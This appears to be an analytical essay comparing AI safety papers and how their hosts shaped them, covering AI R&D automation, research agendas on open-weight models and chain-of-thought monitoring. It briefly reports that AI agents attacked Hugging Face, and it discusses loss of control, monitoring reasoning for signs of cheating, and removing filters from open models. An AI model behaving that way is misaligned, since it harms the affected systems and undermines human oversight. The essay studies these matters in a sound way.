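- Stop people and AI systems from stealing critical AI software, once rapid autonomous improvement is possible.

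A developer in California or Shanghai could follow all four, and none requires a treaty or a new regulator. The phrase "home government" avoids saying which government should be in charge. The reported "general agreement" covers this short list, which the title accurately describes as a "bare minimum", and it is easy to see why 20 people from several countries could accept it.

### January 2026: CSET records two camps

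CSET held a closed workshop in July 2025 that lasted a day and a half, with participants from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Fourteen of them signed the resulting report, and asterisks mark six as co-organisers, lead drafters or both. Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, is listed first. Only four of the 14 worked at CSET during the project, and two of the six marked authors, Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, came from elsewhere. CSET calls the text a workshop report, but outsiders contributed much more to it than that label usually suggests.

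It is hard to count the labs involved. Stephanie Ballard lists Microsoft as her employer. The biographical notes describe Samuel Albanie, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, only as a machine learning researcher focused on evaluations. CSET thanks six other participants who contributed a lot to the discussion but could not join the writing, and doesn't give their employers. One is Nicholas Carlini, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic earlier that year. Lab staff evidently had more influence on the discussion than the author list suggests.

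The closed-door workshop gave CSET some evidence that it could not have found in published papers. A successful researcher told the group that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. CSET uses these accounts to argue that heavy use of AI inside the labs is real and not just marketing. Outsiders can't check the accounts, and CSET balances them with a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

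#### Which assumptions divide the experts?

Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. CSET found that they often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. It describes four:

| Model | What AI automates | What happens to progress |
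|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, explosion | A growing share of research, eventually all of it | Gains compound, from a boost of perhaps 20% to 10, 100 and 1,000 times |
| Productivity multiplier, fizzle | A growing share of research | Each improvement yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | Only some kinds of work | The remaining human work sets the pace |
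| Expanding pie | Existing tasks, while new ones keep appearing | Possibly very fast, but people remain central |

By Amdahl's law, from computer science, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job can go at most 1/(1 − *f*) times faster. Automating half the work at best doubles the speed, and a tenfold gain requires automating 90%. Someone who thinks humans will keep choosing research directions for a long time, and that this takes a tenth of the effort, should therefore expect at most a tenfold acceleration, however good AI becomes at programming.

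In the expanding pie, researchers would keep discovering new kinds of work that progress depends on and that AI can't yet do, whereas under Amdahl's law they would be left with a shrinking list of old tasks.

CSET doubts that a year or two of data would settle the argument, because each camp can explain away evidence against its view. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a lack of general intelligence, while optimists see clumsy software that somebody will soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, optimists expect this to speed up the automation of the rest. Sceptics reply that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so the field is just approaching the next obstacle faster.

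Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the labs. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of costly data from each new field. They also pointed out that experts in many fields can't reach answers by thinking alone and have to run one experiment after another. If they are right, the labs could be automated some time before there are large effects elsewhere, which would give governments some time to react.

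#### What CSET recommended

The discussions "did not settle on strong policy recommendations", so CSET offers a set of options. It gives most space to transparency, which interested participants most. Companies could report indicators such as how they divide research spending, the size of the tasks they give to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. Participants disagreed about whether reporting should be compulsory, and some with government experience praised the information that labs already shared informally. CSET warns that a strict legal duty to report could give company lawyers more say and make the labs less open.

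The other options include whistleblower protections, emergency plans for sudden jumps in capability, and export controls on computing power to slow competitors' automation. CSET also suggests that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services to learn about foreign companies' progress.

In November 2025 *Asterisk* magazine published a list of points on which two well-known opposing groups agree, which CSET says also grew out of discussions at the workshop. Sayash Kapoor, a critic of fast forecasts, co-wrote the list. He attended the workshop and supplied the idea for two of the CSET report's diagrams, but he was among the six who could not help write the report. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, did co-write it. The report still gives the sceptical case plenty of room.

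### September 2026: 22 names and three urgent priorities

Chan and colleagues' paper has the strongest lab presence of the three, but its origins are the least clear. Alan Chan of GovAI and Sören Mindermann of the Cambridge programme may well have led the work. However, GovAI's listing and the press coverage don't show who invited the other authors or how the two organisations divided the work, and they don't mention a workshop.

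#### From a quarter of the work to an explosion

The authors think the newest systems are probably getting closer to the tipping point for an intelligence explosion, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), but they don't claim that one has begun. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported that AI did 26% of its AI research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

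Under Amdahl's law, even if AI did that 26% instantly, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times faster. This calculation is crude, because 26% of the work may not take 26% of the time, and people also use AI for the rest of the work. But it shows how far the labs were from a tenfold acceleration. Chan and colleagues' argument therefore depends on what happens after AI has taken over nearly all of the work.

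Their key number is the return to research effort, which measures how much progress more research brings. Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), a repost of an article by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, gives the fullest press account of it. Below 1, diminishing returns outweigh the gains from more research, and each increase in effort achieves less. At 1 the two effects cancel out, and above 1 progress can keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of past data from three areas of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

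An invented example shows why 1 is the dividing line. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The company starts by doubling its AI workforce. If the return is 0.8, efficiency rises by 0.8 of a doubling, which increases the workforce by the same amount. The next round adds 0.64 of a doubling, and so on.

| Return to research effort | Doublings of the workforce in rounds 1 to 5 | Total |
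|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 1, 1.20, 1.44, 1.73, 2.07 | 7.4 |
| 1.9 | 1, 1.90, 3.61, 6.86, 13.03 | 26.4 |

With a return of 0.8, the total never exceeds five doublings, or 32 times the original workforce, however many rounds follow. This is the outcome CSET calls a fizzle. The last two rows are explosions. The bottom one would multiply the workforce by nearly 90 million in five rounds, which isn't realistic because returns would have to fall at some point. The disagreement is over how long they would stay above 1, and past data provide little evidence about that. Labs also bought far more computing power in the years the data cover, so some of the apparent return on research may come from the extra chips.

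Chan and colleagues estimate that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half if AI did all the research, returns stayed at about the historical level, and neither computing power nor data ran short.

That is less time than it takes to train one large model, which Exame puts at three months or more. Much of such fast progress would have to come from improvements that don't require a new full-length training run. The authors list slow training, limited computing power, diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate among the things that could prevent an explosion. The Axios journalist Olson reported that they consider an explosion "far from certain".

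#### What governments should do

Chan and colleagues describe three dangers. AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, and a small lead could give one company or country overwhelming power. Sina recounts their example of the first danger. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

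They ask policymakers to give urgent priority to three things:

| Priority | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|
| See how far automation has gone | Auditors based inside companies; compulsory reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress, research spending and AI's role in important decisions |
| Be able to steer and limit an explosion | Safety conditions for further development; a speed limit on capabilities; a way to shut down risky experiments; isolated networks; international agreements to slow down, and tools to verify them |
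| Prepare society | Making sure AI follows the law; helping citizens and branches of government to detect and contest harmful uses; emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, job losses and loss of control |

Qubit explains that the auditors have a precedent in the US nuclear regulator, whose inspectors work permanently at power stations. Exame reports that the authors also see a danger in their second priority, because badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

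#### How people responded

The paper got a lot of press coverage, but no detailed rebuttal is known to have been published in the first days after its release. Criticism in the news was mostly about the wider campaign to slow AI down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI strange because the companies asking for a slowdown were also building the most computing capacity. This is a fair point about the companies' motives, but it doesn't show that the paper's calculation is wrong, and people who didn't work at AI labs wrote much of the paper.

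President Trump had mostly given the political answer shortly before the paper came out, when he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. The Italian site Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca* argues that the gap between his position and the paper's is unbridgeable because the White House's main concern was to stay ahead of China.

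Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long criticized such forecasts. He did not help write the paper, according to the Romanian news site HotNews' *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. It isn't known whether anyone asked him to.

The best objections to Chan and colleagues are therefore still the ones in CSET's report. A sceptic could accept Anthropic's 26% but argue that it consists of the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. Chan and colleagues partly accept this. They list hard-to-automate tasks as a possible brake on the feedback loop, but think preliminary evidence points to the loop overcoming it.

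### The three texts side by side

| | *Bare Minimum Mitigations* | *When AI Builds AI* | *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2025 | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Host | Probably the Safe AI Forum | CSET | Cambridge programme and GovAI, division of work unclear |
| Meeting | Two days, 20 people | A day and a half in July 2025 | None known |
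| Lab staff among the authors | None from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind | Microsoft; not every author gives an employer | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and, according to press reports, Meta |
| Who drafted | The authors, who also ran the workshop | Six co-organisers or lead drafters among 14 authors | Unconfirmed; asterisks beside Chan and Mindermann |
| Disagreement | Reports "general agreement" | Sets out both camps and their assumptions | Cautious wording; authors speak only for themselves |
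| Mainly for | AI developers | Policymakers in the US and allied countries | Governments, including their leaders |
| Recommendations | Four safeguards | A menu of options, mostly on transparency | Three urgent priorities, including ways to slow progress |

### Is the host the reason they differ?

The three papers had different hosts, but they agree closely on why automated research is dangerous, more than on any other question. Clymer and colleagues warned that people would understand and control less of the research and would have less time to respond. CSET cites them for both problems and reports that its workshop affirmed both. Chan and colleagues raise the same two, and also treat concentration of power as a separate danger, which CSET had mentioned more briefly.

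This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups were not independent. Mindermann also co-authored *Bare Minimum Mitigations*. Clymer was then at Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, signed CSET's report. When the same few people write for several hosts, changing the host may not bring in many new opinions.

#### Did the facts change?

The later papers make much more forceful recommendations, and the obvious explanation is when they were written. In July 2025 CSET's participants were still discussing whether AI tools made programmers faster at all. By mid-August 2026, according to Sina, OpenAI's research division was getting about 3.1 working days from AI agents for every day its human staff worked. Clymer and colleagues recommended in 2025 that companies watch for agents misusing their computers. Chan and colleagues could cite a real case, because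 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Politics had changed too. By late September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly supported pacing AI development and promised to let outside evaluators in, so Jack Clark and Jakub Pachocki could sign a paper asking for embedded auditors without going far beyond what their bosses had said. That would have been much more awkward for a lab employee in July 2025.

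But if CSET was right that new data can't settle the dispute, the figures from 2026 should have left many sceptics unconvinced. Those figures would explain the firmer tone only among people who already leaned towards the fast view. The date can explain the urgency and some of the specific proposals, but not why the sceptics' arguments, which fill several pages in January, had shrunk to a list of possible brakes by September.

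#### Workshop report or position paper?

The kind of document explains this better than the host does. A workshop report can present both camps' views, but Chan and colleagues wanted governments to act, and someone who thought progress would soon level off had little reason to sign their paper.

CSET's report also contains most of the milder argument. Its participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now. Some of the report's options, including reports on how companies spend their research money and emergency plans for sudden advances, are similar to the September priorities. The same participants could probably have agreed on a short position paper resembling the first and third priorities of Chan and colleagues. They would have had more trouble agreeing on compulsory reporting, and a speed limit would probably have divided them.

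The *Asterisk* article is a small test of this. Two camps that had argued at the CSET workshop wrote down only what they agreed on, so the same discussions led to a different kind of text. The comparison is imperfect because the authors changed, although the host did not.

#### Who was there?

In this comparison, the paper with the most senior lab authors makes the strongest demands and the one with no known frontier-lab author makes the mildest, contrary to the common worry that lab employees will water down a joint paper. A lab's chief scientist may find compulsory reports and a speed limit easier to support than a promise by his own company, because they would apply to every competitor. The labs may have had more influence over what the 22-author paper omits than over what it demands. At least in GovAI's summary, it gives no date for a slowdown and does not define how fast is too fast.

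None of the authors named in GovAI's shortened list or in the press is a prominent defender of the slow view. Perhaps nobody invited such people, or they declined, or they had changed their minds. A published guest list from a workshop would help to distinguish these explanations, but no such list is known.

#### What is left for the host?

The host most clearly affects how each text treats China. The Safe AI Forum brings Chinese and Western scientists together, and Clymer and colleagues, some of them Chinese, proposed safeguards that fit either country. CSET writes for readers in Washington, and its report includes export controls to slow rivals and intelligence work on foreign companies, which a workshop with several Chinese co-authors would probably not have recommended. Chan and colleagues propose verifiable international agreements to slow down but also want governments to clarify how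 deterrence would apply, as one might expect if they want leaders of competing countries to read the same paper.

These differences come from the hosts' purposes more than their neutrality. All three hosts are neutral in the narrow sense that none sells a competing model, but they had different ideas about who should act, and each invited people who could help write for that audience. The guest list is therefore more a part of the host's influence than a rival explanation, because choosing the guests is one of the host's most important decisions. CSET's choice of a closed workshop also gave it anecdotes that participants would not have shared on the record, whereas Chan and colleagues' most striking evidence is figures that the companies had published.

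The host seems to matter much less to readers once the authors are famous. Key4biz describes the September paper as an alarm from Cambridge researchers, although most of its best-known authors work elsewhere. Olson's article for Axios names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but neither Cambridge nor GovAI, so it would probably have read much the same had another university published the paper.

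## What happens when the host is a government or a campaigning body?

Governments and campaign groups also bring rival labs' staff together to write about safety, and they often have firmer aims than a research centre. Two papers from June 2025 make a useful comparison because both recommend which safety problems researchers should work on next. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) records the priorities from a conference that Singapore's government organised. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a meeting that Columbia University hosted with Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which campaigns for open-source software and open AI models.

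### Singapore's list

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. They had a consultation draft from a planning committee of eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark of MIT, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. None of the eight listed a lab or government department as an employer. Five people coordinated the writing, two of them from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator.

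The draft drew on research agendas that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published, so the labs had some influence before their staff arrived. Participants then commented over several rounds, in writing and in person. The final priorities fall into three groups:

- Risk assessment: better tests for dangerous abilities, studies of real-world effects, and ways for outside auditors to examine a model without exposing trade secrets.
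- Development: specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying the result.
- Control: monitoring systems after release, stepping in when they go wrong, tracking AI across the wider economy and helping society to adapt.

Tegmark and colleagues limited the list to technical research and left out AI policy. They also marked some subjects as "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by cooperating, and compared them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Bucknall and colleagues at Oxford applied the same reasoning to rival countries.

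The labs were well represented, with four contributors from Google DeepMind, two each from OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic and Meta. The list of contributors also gives xAI as the affiliation of Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS. Contributors from China included several academics and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but nobody from a large technology company such as Alibaba.

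### Mozilla and Columbia's list

The meeting behind the other agenda, the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, took place in San Francisco on 19 November 2024 with more than 45 participants. A working group of 12 had spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper, which François and colleagues describe as the foundation of their text. They updated the text in April 2025 and named five priorities:

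- more say for the communities that AI affects
- content filters that can keep up with new uses
- safety tools and infrastructure that the whole field can share
- stronger safeguards for AI agents
- broader lists of the harms that AI can cause

Only the fourth would fit Singapore's list without rewording. The others reflect the worries of people who build products on someone else's model, and the hosts wanted those people to attend.

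Each of the two hosts supplied four of the 20 authors. It was a cross-lab paper, with Will Hawkins of Google DeepMind, Joseph Spisak of Meta and Marie Pellat of the French company Mistral among the authors. No author listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation.

Google, Meta and Mistral all let the public download some of their models. Anthropic had never done so, and by the time of the meeting OpenAI had not released a language model this way since 2019. This suggests the subject attracted companies with a stake in openness, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft, which also releases open models, was missing. It isn't clear whether the hosts invited the missing labs.

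### Are open-weight models a risk or a remedy?

Before the participants met, Mozilla and Columbia had coordinated an open letter, published in October 2023 and signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. François and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. They argue that open models let outsiders examine how a system works, and that developers who control their own safety tools are less exposed to a supplier's unexpected updates. They compare the debate with cybersecurity, where a US government agency has judged that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers.

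The Singapore group's view is clearest in its second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had Casper and Mindermann among its three lead writers. The group sees the same benefits in open-weight models, including easier safety research and less concentration of power, but puts more weight on the dangers. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off its external filters, retrain it for harmful purposes and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies. The group estimates that open-weight models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

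Casper and Mindermann also describe what might help. In one experiment, researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data, which made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as methods applied after training did. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge often fail after a few hundred steps of deliberate retraining. Casper and Mindermann think some models would be dangerous with open weights and others would concentrate too much power if they stayed closed.

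François and colleagues left out most of this problem. They covered accidents and misuse by people with little technical skill, and set aside attacks by experienced adversaries. They also set aside changes to a model's initial training, except for filtering out child sexual abuse material, because they were writing for developers who build applications with existing models and cannot change how someone else trained them. They argued, fairly, that the debate over openness had concentrated on malicious users and neglected the careless deployments behind many current harms. They admitted that their focus left important risks unaddressed.

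The reasoning is sound for that audience, but choosing that audience left out the risks that make open-weight models controversial. A reader deciding whether to release a powerful model would learn more from the Singapore text, while someone adding a chatbot to a hospital website would probably learn more from François and colleagues.

| | Singapore, 2025 | Mozilla and Columbia, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
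| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 45 |
| Text before the meeting | Consultation draft by eight academics | Background paper by 12 working-group members |
| Main readers | Researchers, funders and policymakers | Developers who use open models |
| Left out | AI policy research | Skilled attackers and most changes to initial training |
| Frontier labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Google DeepMind, Meta |

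Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab, is the only person named in both texts. The two agendas are therefore closer to independent opinions than the papers on AI R&D automation were, but they are harder to compare because their authors answered different versions of the question.

### What changed in Singapore's second edition?

Singapore repeated the exercise on 18 and 19 May 2026 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and the new report came out in July. A steering committee of 14 replaced the planning committee and kept all eight of its members, so any change of direction came from the new members, the writers, the participants, the host or original members changing their minds.

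The six newcomers were Lee Wan Sie of IMDA; Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore; Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation; and Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body. Singapore's government and the labs' association were now both represented when the draft was first read. The labs may also have been represented by Dawn Song, given her reported post at Meta.

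The lead writers were Casper (by then at Harvard), Mindermann (who had moved to Cambridge) and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. Casper and Mindermann had also coordinated the writing in 2025.

#### A fourth pillar

The most visible change was a new group of priorities on societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm from AI. Casper and Mindermann explain that rising misuse and malfunctions had exposed the limits of prevention. Their examples include cyberattacks, AI-made sexual images of real people, and chatbots that reinforced vulnerable users' harmful beliefs.

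Part of the change is reorganization. The 2025 edition already had sections on monitoring the AI ecosystem and on societal resilience, both at the end of the chapter on control. The writers moved these subjects into their own chapter and added one on infrastructure for AI agents, such as digital identities that let people trace what an agent has done. They also gave more attention to how labs use AI internally, and asked for ways to measure how far and how fast AI R&D is being automated.

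Many people could have wanted the focus on resilience. It is a natural subject for a government, which has to plan for emergencies. Labs might also like it because it shares the burden of safety with hospitals, banks and the police, but it did little to excuse them. Casper and Mindermann write that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods, and that market incentives had not been enough to make them do so. They ask for more transparency from frontier developers. Meserole's place on the committee evidently did not keep such criticism out.

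Alan Chan of GovAI was a contributor, and the passage on measuring AI R&D automation cites research he had published earlier that year. His work clearly influenced the text, but the writers could have read it without inviting him.

#### A companion report on agents

The second addition was a separate report on managing the risks of AI agents. It has ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, making its actions traceable and being able to interrupt it. The report presents these practices, which come partly from companies that develop models and agents, alongside rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

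The host is more likely to have influenced the choice of subject here. The executive summary describes the report as meeting a pressing need from industry, and IMDA had published its own governance framework for agents in January 2026. Practical guidance for companies is also quite different from a list of research problems. Still, agents spread quickly during the year between the two meetings, so a group without government backing might well have picked the same subject.

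### What a state host adds

Singapore's clearest contribution is the mix of companies it brought together. The 2026 contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. None of the earlier workshops in Oxford, San Francisco or Washington produced a text with that mix. Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, so an American university would probably have found it harder to bring its staff together with OpenAI's.

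Neither edition names a US federal official. China's participants in 2026 included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes sent staff both times. The British institute also supplied a lead author for the 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning. So Singapore brought together American and Chinese companies and academics, but not the two governments.

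The second benefit is staff. Four of the seven people in the 2026 secretariat came from IMDA, and university groups rarely have four people to spare for a conference. The other three came from Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

It is harder to call Singapore a purely governmental host because the institute, a campaigning body, helped run the process. Seven people in the 2026 report list the institute as an affiliation, including Tegmark on the steering committee and Ima Bello among the writing coordinators. The report does not call for a pause. The closest it comes is a warning in the conclusion that a race between global powers is in no population's interest. It is unknown whether the institute's staff asked for more.

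The third benefit is continuity. A second edition lets readers see what experts think has changed, and a returning guest can argue again for a point that was rejected the previous year. Other hosts can offer continuity too. Mozilla and Columbia, for example, had held an earlier meeting on how to define openness. But a government can usually find the money for another conference more easily than a research project can, as long as its ministers remain interested.

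### What a state host may cost

A government that wants guests from both the US and Chinese spheres has reason to avoid subjects that would keep either group away. Both editions exclude policy research, and neither has a section on military uses of AI. François and colleagues, by contrast, discuss military uses at length. They criticise the use of targeting systems in Gaza and name Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among companies willing to supply the US national security sector. One co-author is a Meta employee. Mozilla evidently had less to lose from the topic than Singapore would have.

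The writers do not avoid policy entirely. In 2026 they added several pages that sort the research priorities by policy area, from cyberattacks to child safety, while insisting that theirs was "not a policy document". They also say that technical solutions need robust policies to go with them, but they don't choose among policies, for example by saying which models a government should keep off the market.

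Singapore's economic interests also show in the wording. Tegmark and colleagues argue that trust in AI gives "maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash", and the 2026 writers repeatedly describe safety worries as an obstacle to adoption. Both views suit a small trading country that wants businesses to use AI. But plenty of researchers share them, and lab employees would have had little reason to object.

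Open-weight models are another possible case. AI Singapore, a national programme with a representative on both contributor lists, builds language models for South-East Asia on open models from larger companies. A recommendation against releasing such models would have hurt the programme. The text's balanced position could come from that interest, from the open-model developers who attended, or from the evidence, which is mixed.

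Finally, the name "consensus" suggests more agreement than the procedure can establish. The organisers do not report a vote. People are listed because they attended and contributed, and they speak for themselves, not their employers. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to rank the priorities, but they don't describe the disagreement. CSET's workshop report explains its experts' disagreements much better.

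### A Chinese host

The World Internet Conference began in 2014 as a yearly event that China's internet regulator organised in Wuzhen. In 2022 it became an international organisation based in Beijing. The co-leads of its AI safety programme are Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, a co-author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Both contributed to the first Singapore Consensus.

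The programme's first report, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), calls for a global system centred on the United Nations. The writers use the standard Chinese foreign policy phrase "a community with a shared future for humankind". They criticise countries that use export controls and "technological blockades" for strategic advantage, without naming the United States, and describe China's proposals for governing AI favourably.

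The second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is more technical. It assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI, using 22 indicators, and finds most of them better at setting up institutions than at testing models or checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The writers recommend cooperation in five areas:

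- testing models in comparable ways
- verifying that developers and governments keep their safety commitments
- reporting and responding to incidents
- governing agents and open models
- helping countries with less expertise

Much of this list could appear in Singapore's 2026 report without seeming out of place. The executive summary leaves out the slogans and the complaint about export controls. The writers also treat loss of control over AI as a possible catastrophe that needs attention before it happens, so a Chinese host did not prevent them from discussing the most alarming risks. They do exclude military uses, which they call an important part of the subject but outside the focus of their research.

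Readers who see Ó hÉigeartaigh's name may assume more shared control than the documents support. He co-leads the programme but is not in the writing group for either report. In 2026 that group had 11 members, including Zeng, all from Chinese institutions or the conference's own staff. More than 50 organisations contributed or commented, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and the AI company MiniMax, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft. The writers take responsibility for their own interpretations and say these represent no individual, institution or country. That makes the report closer to a workshop report than a jointly signed paper, although its description of sources and methods doesn't mention a workshop.

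The conference and Singapore drew on some of the same people. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on Singapore's steering committee and contributed to the 2026 Chinese report. At least five of Singapore's other contributors also worked on that report, four of them from Western nonprofits. The main difference in guests is that the American labs went to Singapore but not to the Chinese conference. They may have declined an invitation or never received one.

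### How much of this can anyone prove?

The best evidence that a host's rules affect what experts publish comes from people who wrote for two hosts in the same year. Bengio, Song, Chan and Mindermann all contributed to the July 2026 Singapore report and signed the September paper on an intelligence explosion. The July report called for researchers to study how plausible and how close such an explosion was, and to work out red lines. The September paper called for governments to be ready to impose a speed limit on AI progress.

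The Hugging Face attack came after the Singapore meeting, which explains some of the difference, and the co-authors had also changed. But Singapore's published rule against policy research would have excluded the September recommendations even if everyone at the meeting had supported them. Officials may have insisted on that rule, or the eight academics may have proposed it in 2025 because they expected to agree on science more easily than on policy.

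Export controls on AI chips are a rougher test of the host's influence. CSET, in Washington, included them among its options. The 2025 Chinese-hosted report attacked them. The 2026 Singapore report recommends research on tracking computing power, including illegal sales, but takes no position on whether countries should restrict it. These positions closely match the hosts' situations, but the writers' nationalities could explain the pattern equally well, and hosts usually choose writers from nearby.

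| Host | On record | Only an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's government | Policy research was out of scope twice, and IMDA staff helped to coordinate the writing | That officials kept out proposals to slow AI down, or softened the text on open models |
| Mozilla and Columbia | They publicly defended openness a year before the meeting and supplied eight of 20 authors | That they narrowed the scope to spare open models from criticism |
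| World Internet Conference | All the writers were from Chinese institutions or the conference's staff, and they left out military uses | That Chinese officials asked for particular wording or omissions |

Mozilla's case shows that the right-hand column may matter little in practice. Its hosts didn't need to interfere with the drafting, because they had announced their opinion, chosen openness as the subject and invited people who were interested in it. Singapore's organisers could answer more of the open questions than anyone else by publishing the comments and the draft they sent out in April 2025. They don't appear to have done so, so outsiders can't tell which changes came from the labs, the officials or the academics who wrote the first version.

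## Is a workshop needed? The 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) is a position paper with 41 authors and no founding workshop on record, whereas Singapore's organisers gathered more than 100 people to agree on a list of research priorities. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni recruited the other 39 authors. When the paper was published, Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, so neither worked for a frontier lab. The paper is therefore a good test of whether drafting by people outside the labs can replace a meeting.

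The 2025 paper is about monitoring the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. People or another AI system can read these steps and look for signs that the model is about to cheat or do damage. This is possible as a side effect of how recent models work. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which can do only so much step-by-step work before it has to write something down. On long problems the text therefore serves as the model's working memory, and people can mostly understand it because models learn from human writing.

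Companies could lose this advantage through choices they make for other reasons, such as training models to produce reasoning that looks nice or adopting designs that do more of the reasoning internally. Korbak and colleagues therefore call the opportunity fragile and recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety methods.

### Two outside writers and three advisers

The best account of who wrote the paper is one sentence at the end of a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Korbak (2025) said there that he wrote it with Balesni and that Bowen Baker, Vlad Mikulik and Rohin Shah advised them. The title page lists the three advisers, who worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind respectively, as equal senior authors. Having one adviser from each company was probably easier for these rivals to accept than a paper led by one of them. Nobody has said publicly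 who proposed the subject or when the advisers joined.

Of the 41 authors, 11 were from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, and one each from Meta and Amazon. Six were from Korbak's institute, including him. The 36 who were neither first nor senior authors are listed in two alphabetical groups of 18, one before the senior authors and one after. This may separate larger contributors from smaller ones, but the authors don't explain the order.

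The paper lists four more people as expert endorsers: Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic. An endorser can presumably support a paper without taking responsibility for its wording, so endorsements are another way to add the support of well-known people without involving them in the drafting.

The authors don't mention a workshop in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, in Korbak's talk or in the post of the same title that announced the paper on the online forum LessWrong. The UK AI Security Institute lists the paper among its own research and doesn't mention a workshop either. Some of the authors may have met privately, and the idea quite likely came out of informal conversations between researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

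#### What did the work of a meeting?

A workshop gives people a shared background, which most of these authors already had. Five of OpenAI's six signatories had co-written the company's March 2025 study of how reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. Four of Anthropic's five signatories and two of the endorsers had worked on a study that spring of how accurately models report their own reasoning. Shah and two of his colleagues at Google DeepMind released research on monitoring in July, shortly before the joint paper.

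Korbak and colleagues cite that July research, so they were still revising their text in the month they released it. Researchers had tested the basic idea in 2023, but the phrase "CoT monitoring" (CoT is short for chain of thought) first appeared in the research literature in OpenAI's March study. The 41-author paper came out four months later, much faster than the 12 to 15 months that three earlier papers took after their workshops. The comparison is a little unfair, because those papers were much longer and covered less familiar ground.

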